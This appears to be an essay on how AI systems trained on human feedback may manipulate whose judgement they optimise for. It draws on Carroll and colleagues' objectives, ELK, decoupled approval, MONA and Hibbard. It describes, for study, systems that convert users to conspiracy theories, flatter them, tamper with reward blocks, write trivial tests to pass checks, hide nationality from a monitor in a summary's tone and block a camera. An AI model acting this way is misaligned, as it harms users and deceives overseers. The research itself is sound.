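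In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri (2022) objects that rationality does not fix the weights given to a person's different selves, which often decide the result. She discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present Fernando values the gift at 10 and the portraits at 0, while the retired Fernando values the gift at 0 and the portraits at 6. He should then sign if his retired self gets less than 0.625 of the total weight, and keep the money if it gets more.

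Pettigrew offers guidance on the weights but does not claim that rationality requires it. He suggests giving more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, with more shared memories and values, and some weight to past selves if the present self is benefiting from their sacrifices. This guidance favours Fernando's gift. But Burri also introduces Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. The same guidance favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. One could add a rule that morally better values count for more, but then that rule would decide the case instead of the formula.

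A vote gives uncomfortable results in Bob's case. Suppose both possible Bobs vote and influenced Bob has weight *w*. Leaving Bob alone then scores $10(1-w)-100w$ per step, and showing him conspiracy theories scores $-100(1-w)+100w$. The conspiracy theories win once *w* exceeds about 0.355, so they win easily if the two Bobs have equal votes. Influenced Bob wins because his numbers are larger, but adding up the votes assumes that numbers from two different selves are comparable.

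Giving distant selves less weight would protect Bob from a sudden conversion. It would protect him less from a slow one if he reset the weights every month, because he would change little from one month to the next. The rule would also give less weight to the energised Diana, whose judgement many people trust more than the tired Diana's.

### Better off, as judged by whom?

Governments face the same question when they steer people's choices. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended changes in how choices are presented, such as putting fruit where diners see it first. Such nudges leave every option open and are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

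The economist Robert Sugden objected in 2017 that this test does not specify which judgement counts. A diner may plan to skip dessert, then order cake and enjoy it. Sugden saw no good reason to treat the plan as the diner's real preference and the cake as a mistake. In his view, behavioural economists often assume that a perfectly consistent person is hidden inside the real one, though there is no psychological evidence of one. Wishing to eat better is also not the same as asking a cafeteria manager to intervene.

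Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing several situations. Some people already know what they want, like a driver who uses satellite navigation to reach a chosen address, and a nudge helps them get it. Others admit to a self-control problem and welcome help. But sometimes people would be content with either of two results, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer, and Sunstein conceded that the test then gives no unique answer. He suggested that officials might look at people's welfare directly, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

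This reply works well for most nudges, because the position of the fruit seldom changes anyone's values. It works less well for an assistant that talks to someone every day, because those conversations can change the person's values. When Alice first asks her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, she is asking for help with self-control, and refusing passes the test. But after the assistant has soothed her worries, ordering the burgers also passes.

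Sugden would rather give people good opportunities than try to satisfy their supposed true preferences. An assistant that followed this approach would offer Alice both salads and burgers and let her choose, though it would still have to put one of them first.

### If the first self is the judge

The obvious way to stop a system from choosing its own judge is to fix the judge at the start, which Carroll and colleagues call the *initial-reward* objective. Its formula replaces $\theta_H$ in the final-reward formula with $\theta_0$, the person's cognitive state at the start. This works for natural Bob. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −300, so the system leaves him alone.

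But suppose the system learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Three steps of conspiracy theories now score 300, and leaving him alone scores −300, so the system keeps supplying the theories. If Bob loses interest and asks it to stop, his new opinion doesn't affect the score, and the highest-scoring policy is to convert him back. Holding a person to the values they had when the system learned them is called *lock-in*. Learning Bob's preferences again every year might not help, because the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist, and he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

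A therapy chatbot could do similar harm. If it learned a user's preferences while the user still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might keep encouraging those patterns when the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Lock-in can also prevent harmless discoveries. In the kitchen game Overcooked, a human who so far enjoys only carrying plates might try carrying an onion and come to like it. A robot could best serve the human's first preferences by blocking the way to the onions.

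Some people want to be held to their earlier values. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Unlike Alice, Ulysses knew when the danger would be over. Alice may have a good reason to change her mind next year, and an assistant that scores everything by her first judgement would ignore that reason.

A system serving the first self can still have reason to act in ways that change it. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate the life. The first Derek scores being a poet highest, so the assistant turns him into one and keeps him at it, although the Derek who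 has to live that way scores it at −10 per step. The assistant gains nothing from Derek coming to hate the life, which is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted.

In another of their examples, the system gets a person what he originally wanted by changing him. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. The original Charlie would be fully satisfied with that amount, but the anxious Charlie rates it −5.

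### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time, final and initial reward. *Natural-shift reward* scores each step as the person would have judged it at that point without the system. This allows people to develop, but only as they would have anyway. *Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's current judgement but rules out any policy that alters how they develop. Under *myopic reward*, the system optimises one step at a time. *Privileged reward* uses the judgement of one self that the designer has picked as the right judge.

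The last objective, which they call ParetoUD, gives every self a veto. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$. The system may use a policy only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

so no self that the person could become may prefer that the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it uses one that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The table shows what each objective recommends when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is ambitious and Diana is tired, over at least three steps.

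| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her to exercise |
| Final reward | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | Nudge her to exercise |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
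| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| Every self must accept (ParetoUD) | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Final reward has an especially odd result in Derek's case. The system makes him a poet and stops just before the end, presumably so that his ambitious self returns to score his years as a poet.

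Apart from privileged reward, which leaves the hard choice to the designer, only two objectives leave both Bob and Derek alone, and those two also leave Diana alone. The veto still permits some influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst result, so the system may encourage either career. But natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, perhaps nobody should build the system.

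This pattern arises because a system that acts when a person's selves disagree has to override at least one of them. If the self that prevails is one the system can create, or wants something that will change the person, the system may change the person. If every self has a veto, the system can act only where all of them agree. The veto may also become stricter as systems become more capable, because it extends to every self the system could produce. A system that could turn Bob into almost anyone could act only in ways that almost anyone would accept.

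This does not prove that every possible objective fails. Carroll and colleagues tested eight rules on a few small examples, and all eight add up scores for separate steps. The scores also can't directly express what people think about being changed. For example, Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less, which he could achieve by spending time with a more frivolous friend. Someone who knew only how Giang rates serious and frivolous evenings would not know that he welcomes the change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without any general theory of whose judgement counts.

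### A wiser self

The judge could be a hypothetical self. If asked what is good for them, many people would defer to a version of themselves who knew more and had thought about it longer. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer of this kind in 1952. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

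Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find out what such a self would say, and doubt both. The first is to infer it from the person's ordinary behaviour by correcting for their errors. This is impossible without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of wishes and errors, as with the weak chess player who might be trying to lose. The second is to put the person into the ideal state and ask them, but Firth's observer would have to know and perceive everything, which no user will ever do. Even if the system knew what the ideal self would say, the problem of Derek would remain, because serving that self could still turn the actual person into somebody else.

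The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the idea, has criticised a stronger version of it, on which the idealised self's attitudes make something valuable for a person. He grants that idealisation handles plain mistakes well. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin would stop if they knew. The customers with the wrong television made this sort of mistake. But real people also have conflicting and half-formed values. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into one consistent set, but different procedures could give different sets.

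Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it. If that self has read it, it will say the novel gave it insight, while the altruist may call the novel brainwashing. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machinery whose value it cannot explain to him, and it considers a world of happy puppies a terrible mistake. On the view he is criticising, there is no independent truth about value that could settle whether this being understands more than he does or has gone wrong.

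Asking the person which procedure to trust does not settle the question. Their present answer comes from the same confusion that the procedure was meant to resolve, and their idealised answer depends on having already chosen a procedure. Carlsmith concludes that people can treat hypothetical selves as advisers but must decide for themselves how much authority to give them. Someone who believes in objective values can avoid part of this criticism, because the idealised self would then have a truth to discover, but they would still need to know which kind of reflection leads to it.

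A modest version of the idea may be enough for Alice. Her assistant could tell her how the burgers are likely to affect her health and give her time to think, and she could still follow every step herself. The less the imagined Alice resembles the real one, the harder it is for anyone to check the assistant's claims about what the imagined Alice would want. An assistant that relied on the imagined Alice's judgement could overrule the real Alice both before and after her change of mind.

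### When a change of mind is legitimate

The scores that Bob's and Diana's cases share would also fit a story about education. A pupil might dread books until a tutor won her over, and then want the tutor to keep bringing them even on days when she didn't feel like reading. A designer could pick a suitable judge for each story by hand, but a general assistant or a news feed involves far too many cases for that. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the stories, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant.

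The scores leave out how the change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Lock-in would count as preventing legitimate changes.

Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it happens, not by the values that result. She gives most weight to how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects they are missing something in jazz and keeps going to concerts until they love it has directed the change, unlike someone who comes to love jazz because a cult has used drugs and psychological pressure on them. A person whose recommender keeps playing them jazz videos is somewhere in between. They could have stopped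 watching, but they never set out to acquire the taste, and the company may have designed the feed to make stopping difficult.

Alice could have told her assistant to stop soothing her at any time. But she may not have known that it was soothing her to win her approval, and the soothing weakened the worry that might have made her object. Control over a change therefore has to include knowing that it is happening and still being able to care about it. But the ability to stop can't be strictly necessary, because nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent, and few people would call the change in a parent's values illegitimate for that reason. A free choice isn't always sufficient either, since someone may freely take a first step that makes each further step harder to refuse. Ammann offers self-direction only as a starting point for an account of legitimacy.

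Another possible test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. Flattery, unlike a good argument, can persuade people of almost any opinion. Carlsmith points out that this test is too strict, because it would also rule out people's attachment to whichever town and family they grew up in. It is also too lenient, because some manipulative messages might work for only one conclusion.

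These tests are rough, but they distinguish the cult from the concerts, which the converts' satisfaction can't do. To apply them, a developer would need to know what the assistant told people, what it left out and whether they could have refused, none of which is included in a later rating. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for models of people's values that capture how those values change through growth, reflection and deliberation, but this is still a research aim, not a working method.

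The trainer could ask Diana on a calm morning, when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from a run, whether she wants nudges on evenings when she is tired. If she agrees, the trainer is no longer imposing the energised Diana's standards on the tired one. Bob could have given an equally clear answer before he saw his first conspiracy theory.

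## Does it help to ask before the action is taken?

The main argument for foresight judgement is that the action can't have changed the person judging it, because it hasn't happened yet. If a recommender had asked natural Bob whether he wanted conspiracy theories, he would have said no, and nothing it showed him afterwards could have altered that answer.

An early date alone does not make something a foresight judgement. Before it acts, a system can also predict what the person will say afterwards and take the action with the best predicted answer. Write $f(a)$ for the course of events that the system predicts if it takes action $a$, $\theta_0$ for the person's cognitive state now, and $\theta_a$ for the state in which those events would leave them. Let $R$ score the whole course of events. The two rules are then

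$$\text{foresight:}\;\;\max_a R_{\theta_0}(f(a))\qquad\qquad\text{predicted later judgement:}\;\;\max_a R_{\theta_a}(f(a))$$

Both rules use the same forecast. With Bob's scores, the foresight rule leaves him alone, but predicted later judgement converts him, as final reward does.

Like the initial-reward objective, the foresight rule can hold people to values they have outgrown. Developers can reduce this problem by having the system ask again before each action, so that the answers reflect the person's current values. But a system that plans several actions ahead would then gain by changing Bob before the next question. Asking before acting therefore protects him only if the system also has no reason to influence his later answers.

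### Choosing between predicted futures

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a training scheme that relies on judgements made before the action is taken. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with more machinery than its owner knows how to operate. One model learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the highest predicted rating. People needn't understand the actions, because they judge only the predicted results, but they haven't experienced any of the outcomes they rate.

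A video can look fine because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. A model that predicts the video correctly in the second case must, in some sense, have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" truthfully, a problem they call *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. People can check the answers only in situations they understand. In those situations, a model that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe does just as well as one that gives the true answer. Their report describes how each simple training method it considers could produce the first kind of model.

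Even a full solution would answer only plain questions, such as whether the people in the video are real and have eaten. Christiano and colleagues call this *narrow* elicitation. It wouldn't reveal that someone had manipulated those people into adopting new values, so the scheme needs another defence against manipulation.

### The paperclip advertisement

The report explains that defence with the example of a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and chooses a ten-second advertisement for one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. A system that scored events by the viewer's later conclusions would help the marketer.

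Asking in advance works here only if the question is about the outcome. The advertisement looks like any other, so the viewer would have no reason to refuse it, and watching it to judge it would defeat the purpose of asking first. But a life spent making paperclips looks bad to nearly everyone who hasn't seen the advertisement.

Christiano and colleagues turn this into a comparison between the viewer's possible selves. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among the selves that the many possible advertisements would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a thousand advertisements, each producing a different self. The self who saw the marketer's advertisement scores the paperclip life at 100, and the other 999 score it at −10. The average is about −9.9, so the system should avoid that outcome. Nobody has to know how the advertisement works, or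 even that it was manipulative.

The report acknowledges that a rare opinion isn't always a manipulated one. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, the majority would outvote the few who breathed ordinary air. The report therefore lets other arguments override the average, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. A viewer made wiser by one unusual book would need a similar exception, but it is less clear what argument would justify it. The report presents averaging as its best current guess, one that would need much more work to make precise.

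### How hindsight comes back

Jonathan Uesato's 2022 post *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK* examines the role of early judgement in this scheme. The scheme already uses some hindsight, because the predicting model learns from what followed past actions, but it uses foresight to choose between futures. If developers kept everything else the same but let the people living in each future rate it, the best-rated futures would be those in which the system had manipulated people into liking them, or at least into praising them. Narrow questions would not expose the manipulation, because the diamond would be on its pedestal and the people would be alive and well.

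The same failure can return even if the judges live in the present. Anyone can see what is wrong with the paperclip future, but a realistic future might contain strange technologies, new ideologies and unfamiliar ways of living. Its inhabitants look happy, but today's judges can't tell whether their lives have gone well or something has manipulated them. If the judges trust the inhabitants, who know their own world best, and rank futures by how happy the inhabitants seem, they are again using $\theta_a$ instead of $\theta_0$ and will give the paperclip future a high score.

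A judge who is asked before the action can still end up relying on hindsight, depending on what the forecast shows her. If it shows Alice's meals, blood tests and evening activities, she can apply her present standards to them. If it is a report that the future Alice would write about her own life, the present Alice mostly reads the future Alice's opinion. In the extreme case, the forecast is a single satisfaction score, and the present Alice can only pass it on. A company that chose between assistants by forecasting their users' survey answers would have the same problem, however early it made the forecast.

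Christiano replied that he didn't expect the necessary judgements to be very hard. He compared them to deciding what to do tomorrow and trusting tomorrow's self to decide about the day after, which the ELK report extends into a long chain of future selves. He thought people's reasoning would not have to keep pace with AI, because their AI systems could protect them while they took their time. He was much less confident that people would choose well, since that is difficult even without AI.

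Under Christiano's approach, judges would decide in advance what they want to be influenced by, rather than inspect each action for manipulation. Alice might list her doctor, her sister and a cookery course, and leave out her assistant's soothing remarks. Christiano conceded that such lists could be hard to write, because people form their views partly through others who compete to influence them and may have their own AI advisers.

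Who is right depends largely on how far ahead the judges must look. Alice could understand everything in a forecast of her next week. But if the forecast covers ten years in which an assistant suggests what she reads and whom she meets, her future self might have reasons she can't follow, and she would then be tempted to defer to that self.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Asking a person before every action would be slow. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues look for a way to get most of the benefit of asking first without making the system wait. One of their examples is a personal assistant trained on its user's reported satisfaction.

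One method uses *approval*, a score that a person gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the person to score the other, and training uses only that score to adjust the policy. This is a form of *decoupled feedback*, which means feedback on an action that has not affected the person giving it. The action carried out may still distort the person's score, but that score is for the other action.

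Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's honest ratings are 5 for practical help and 2 for flattery, but that flattering them adds 10 to whatever rating they give next. If the system asks for a rating of what it has just done, help gets 5 and flattery gets 12, so it learns to flatter. Now suppose the system chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and flatters half the time. Help is then rated 5 or 15, depending on whether the system has just flattered the user, for an average of 10. Flattery is rated 2 or 12, for an average of 7. Help is ahead by 3 points, the same gap as in the user's honest ratings.

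To prove this in general, let $\delta(k)$ be the honest approval of the action $k$ in the question, $c$ the distortion, and $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ the change in the system's internal numbers that makes $k$ more likely. The average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The distortion therefore has no effect on average. We can separate the expression into two terms this way only if $c$ doesn't depend on which action the question is about.

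Flattery that puts someone in a generous mood may satisfy this condition, but Bob's conversion does not. Seeing conspiracy theories raises his rating of them and lowers his rating of everything else. If the system shows them on a share $p$ of occasions and Bob answers after each one, the calculation is the same as in the weighted vote between the two Bobs, and showing them gets the higher rating once $p$ exceeds about 0.355. A system that starts by choosing at random will therefore learn to convert Bob, while one that starts by showing conspiracy theories only occasionally will learn to stop showing them.

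Uesato and colleagues call such cases self-aggrandising actions, and suspect that the method may still work if the system takes them rarely enough. In Armstrong's terms, decoupled approval gives a system no reason to create a yes-man, whose ratings of everything go up together, but it may still reward creating a fanatic.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where a system collects apples. The world stores the system's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the system received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

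| How the system learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the system could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had recognised tampering by an earlier system almost perfectly, but the system trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46 per cent of episodes. Training on approval alone, without the separate question, removed most of the tampering. Systems trained this way still altered blocks they came across, but did not go looking for them.

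A program that had learned from the true rewards gave the approval, so the approval was accurate by design. The experiment is good evidence about systems that interfere with the recording of feedback, but it could not test whether a system would change a person's preferences, because no person took part.

### One step at a time

The apple experiment suggests that much of the danger comes from letting a system benefit later from what it does now. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), develops this idea. It pairs a short-sighted system with people or models that look ahead when they score it.

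In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a forecast of the step's usefulness:

$$\text{ordinary:}\;\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{j\geq i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\qquad\quad\text{MONA:}\;\;\max_{a_i}\;\big(r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer scores each step without seeing what comes of it in the real world, and training strengthens or weakens the step by that score alone. MONA keeps the foresight that people put into a reward but removes the foresight that a system develops by optimising for later rewards, a distinction that Farquhar, Lindner and Shah draw in a blog post about the method, also called *MONA*.

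In the earlier example, clickbait gets a better immediate rating than news, 3 against 2, but it leaves the user disillusioned, so its total over two steps is lower, 4 against 5. A user who foresees this would score news higher, and the short-sighted system would serve news, but a user who doesn't would score clickbait at 3 + 3 = 6, and the system would serve clickbait.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, while an ordinary system has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA system still has an incentive to mislead whoever scores the current step. Alice's assistant would gain nothing by soothing her today so that she approves of burgers tomorrow. But if she likes being soothed, the assistant gets her approval immediately, and she loses interest in her health as a side effect. The paper lists sycophancy among the problems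 that MONA cannot solve.

### Easy tests, coded loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same scores. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a description of a programming problem into tests, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then code that did little more than pass them. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gives the example of a test that expects a count of zero for an empty list, followed by code that always returns zero. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but better on held-out tests it had not written.

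In the second setting, Gemini assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary system made nearly perfect decisions and hardly ever triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For instance, when the researchers changed a Welsh teacher into an otherwise identical English one, the system described the same finances more doubtfully. The MONA system was right about 70 per cent of the time, the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

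The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary system still hid it. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning it from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a system learned a hidden code for profit, but not that the monitor caused this.

The third setting is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box in the hole earns one point, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box there. A system that plans far enough ahead pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view, then gets both boxes into the hole. The MONA system, which looked one step ahead and got accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. With errors added to the approval, systems needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, some planning distance gave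 good results without cheating.

In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Lindner explained why MONA produced good tests. If correct but trivial tests earned as much reward as thorough ones, MONA would give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner thinks the scoring model favoured thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, much as a human reviewer would find trivial tests odd. The researchers didn't test a scorer that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, and the scorer's mild preference probably led the model to write thorough ones.

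### What the judges cannot foresee

A system that depends on its judges' foresight gives up good actions that they fail to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored the move before seeing the rest of the game would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such moves. Silver and Sutton had this loss in mind when they criticised "prejudgement".

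A system whose actions are judged in advance can still do more than its judges could. It can take a plan they understand and carry it out faster and on a larger scale, or propose a plan they would never have thought of and explain why it should work. But an explanation can also persuade people of a bad plan, and the paper warns that letting the system argue for its actions makes it more likely to mislead the overseer. The researchers intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, with mistakes that nobody could reliably detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

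Ordinary mistakes in approving actions need not be serious. In a discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers gives the example of a system that is booking a table and wrongly gets approval to open the menu. At the next step, the overseer can see the mistake and approve going back. The researcher would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. This would catch many errors, but it would help less with advice about changing jobs, where the first result may be a pleasant conversation with a recruiter, which doesn't show whether the change is a good idea.

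Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection in 2020, before MONA existed. As Filan recounts it, a person reads the first paragraph of a book by an AI system and imagines the rest to decide whether to approve. They picture a book they will enjoy and that will sell well, and don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. Their approval then rewards the first step of a long manipulation, even though the system looks only one step ahead.

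Defenders of approval answer that a dangerous plan would need approval many times, and that a person would probably object at some stage, such as when the system started to take control of things it didn't need. Ngo replies that these approvals are not independent. The person asks at every step whether it will lead to a good book, so a mistake about what makes a good book affects every approval. This seems right when the judge is wrong about which outcomes are good. A judge who can recognise a bad outcome and only misjudges single steps has many chances to notice the problem. Bob, who objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, is in this position if somebody shows him where the videos lead.

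### Showing people the outcome first

The shopping experiments support asking after the outcome, because by then the customer knows which television the shop is selling and no longer relies on a bad prediction. The paperclip advertisement supports asking beforehand. Bob can already predict what the recommender will show him, and asking early prevents the experience from changing how he judges it.

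A person has to choose between these protections only if they can't learn about an outcome without living through it. A simulation can give them that information before the action is taken. The table uses the earlier numbers for a shop that falsely claims a television is 8K and for one step of conspiracy theories.

| When the person judges | Lie about the television | Conspiracy theories for Bob |
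|---|---|---|
| Before, relying on the system's description or on what they already know | +0.9 | −100 |
| After living through the outcome | −0.4 on average | +100 |
| Before, with a sound simulation of the outcome | −0.4 on average | −100 |

Only the last row gives both actions a negative score. Alice could use the same arrangement when she first gets her assistant. A separate program would forecast her next three months twice, once with an assistant that soothes her and once with one that keeps encouraging her to eat well. The forecasts would cover her meals, her weight, how often she worries and whether she still wants to look after her health. She could then see that the soothed Alice is content, and decide by her present standards whether she wants to become that person.

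Asking before the action works only if the assistant has not already swayed the judge. In RLHS, which shows judges simulated consequences, the simulated customer judges after talking to the chatbot. This does no harm as long as the conversation can affect only beliefs, because the simulation corrects them. But if weeks of soothing had already changed what Alice wants, an accurate simulation of the burgers would please her. She therefore has to judge before those conversations, and the forecast has to come from a source that the assistant's words cannot influence.

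Farquhar and colleagues are warier of simulated outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, they let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the approval. The system again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, and the frozen copy detected it. They consider approval based on simulated outcomes less safe than approval based on an overseer's own prediction. For future superhuman systems, they argue that combining foresight with other defences against sycophancy would be safer than using hindsight feedback.

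Their result limits the reconciliation without refuting it. The approval in that experiment was an automatic score that rewarded the use of nationality, and nobody looked at how the decisions were made. Even a person who read the loan summaries might not have noticed the difference in tone. A simulation can correct a judge's mistaken predictions, but if the judge would approve of the outcome for bad reasons, it helps the system optimise more precisely for that approval. Relying on simulated outcomes is therefore safest where people can recognise a problem when they see it, as Alice could with her own diet, and riskier where a system can find strategies that look good even in a faithful simulation.

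The simulation would also have to predict how Alice will change. If it predicted the burgers but not her fading interest in health, it would show her three pleasant months, and she might approve of them. Even an accurate forecast would not remove Paul's difficulty about transformative experience, since it can show Alice what she will do and say but perhaps not what it will be like to be her later self. None of these experiments let people whose wishes could change see that change in advance and choose.

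Most people who use an assistant have been talking to it for some time before anyone asks for their judgement. Alice can give an uninfluenced judgement on the day she gets her assistant, but after a year of conversations it may already have changed her.

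## Can the judge be put out of the system's reach?

Even if nobody can stop an assistant from influencing Alice, its designers can try to make sure it gains nothing by doing so. They can evaluate the assistant using the judgement of someone it cannot change, or give it no credit for the effects of changing Alice.

### People as they are now

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that such a system might alter people so that they look happier. His replacement is a scoring rule with three arguments. The first, $h_m$, is the record of everything the system has observed so far, from which it learns a model of the world and the people in it. The second, $h_x$, is the moment at which people judge, and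 the third, $h'$, is the possible future that they judge. Leaving out the averages over chance, the rule is

$$U(h_m,h_x,h')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d(h_x,h')$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive now. The number $u_d(h_x,h')$, between 0 and 1, is the model's prediction of the value that person $d$, as they are at moment $h_x$, would give to future $h'$. If $h_x$ is the end of the future in question, people judge the world they have ended up in, as under final reward. Hibbard sets $h_x$ to the present, so the system can still change people, but its actions can no longer affect the versions of them who judge. If natural Bob is the judge, a future in which he demands conspiracy theories scores badly however happy he is in it.

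The judges are simulations. The system runs its model at two points in time and connects them, so that a simulated present-day Bob can explore the simulated future through interactive images and sound before scoring it. The final version of the rule also gives extra weight to the least satisfied people.

If the system always judged by the values people held on one date, it would lock those values in. Hibbard thinks people would come to see a world run on their old values as a catastrophe, so he has the system relearn their values regularly, perhaps at every step. But these updates can give the system a reason to keep people from changing. Suppose Alice wants salads today but, left to herself, would want burgers by next year. A system that foresees this expects to order burgers after the update, which today's Alice would score badly, so it does better by her current values if it keeps her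 wanting salads.

Hibbard recognises that a system might also delete the updates from its own program. To prevent this, he makes updates a fixed part of the program instead of an action the system can choose, but this doesn't stop the system from influencing Alice. Designers could also make the system plan as if no update would come. It would then have no reason to delay her change of mind, but it might prepare badly for her new wishes, for instance by ordering three years of salad deliveries.

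In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, a note on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Hibbard (2019) asks how present people would value futures in which their values have changed. His design depends heavily on the answer. If people disliked all such futures, the system would try to keep everyone as they are until the next update. If they cared only whether future people seemed content, they would approve of Bob's conversion, and his later self would in effect be the judge again. The simulation also shows only a short period at the end of each future. A judge could see that someone had come to love jazz, but might not learn whether the cause was years of concerts or a cult.

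Such a system would need a detailed model of every person. Hibbard calls the design very intrusive and says nobody could compute its equations exactly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that an AI model that understands someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could also produce the content most likely to persuade them. The scoring rule is meant to give the system no reason to use its knowledge this way, but an error in approximating the rule could give it one.

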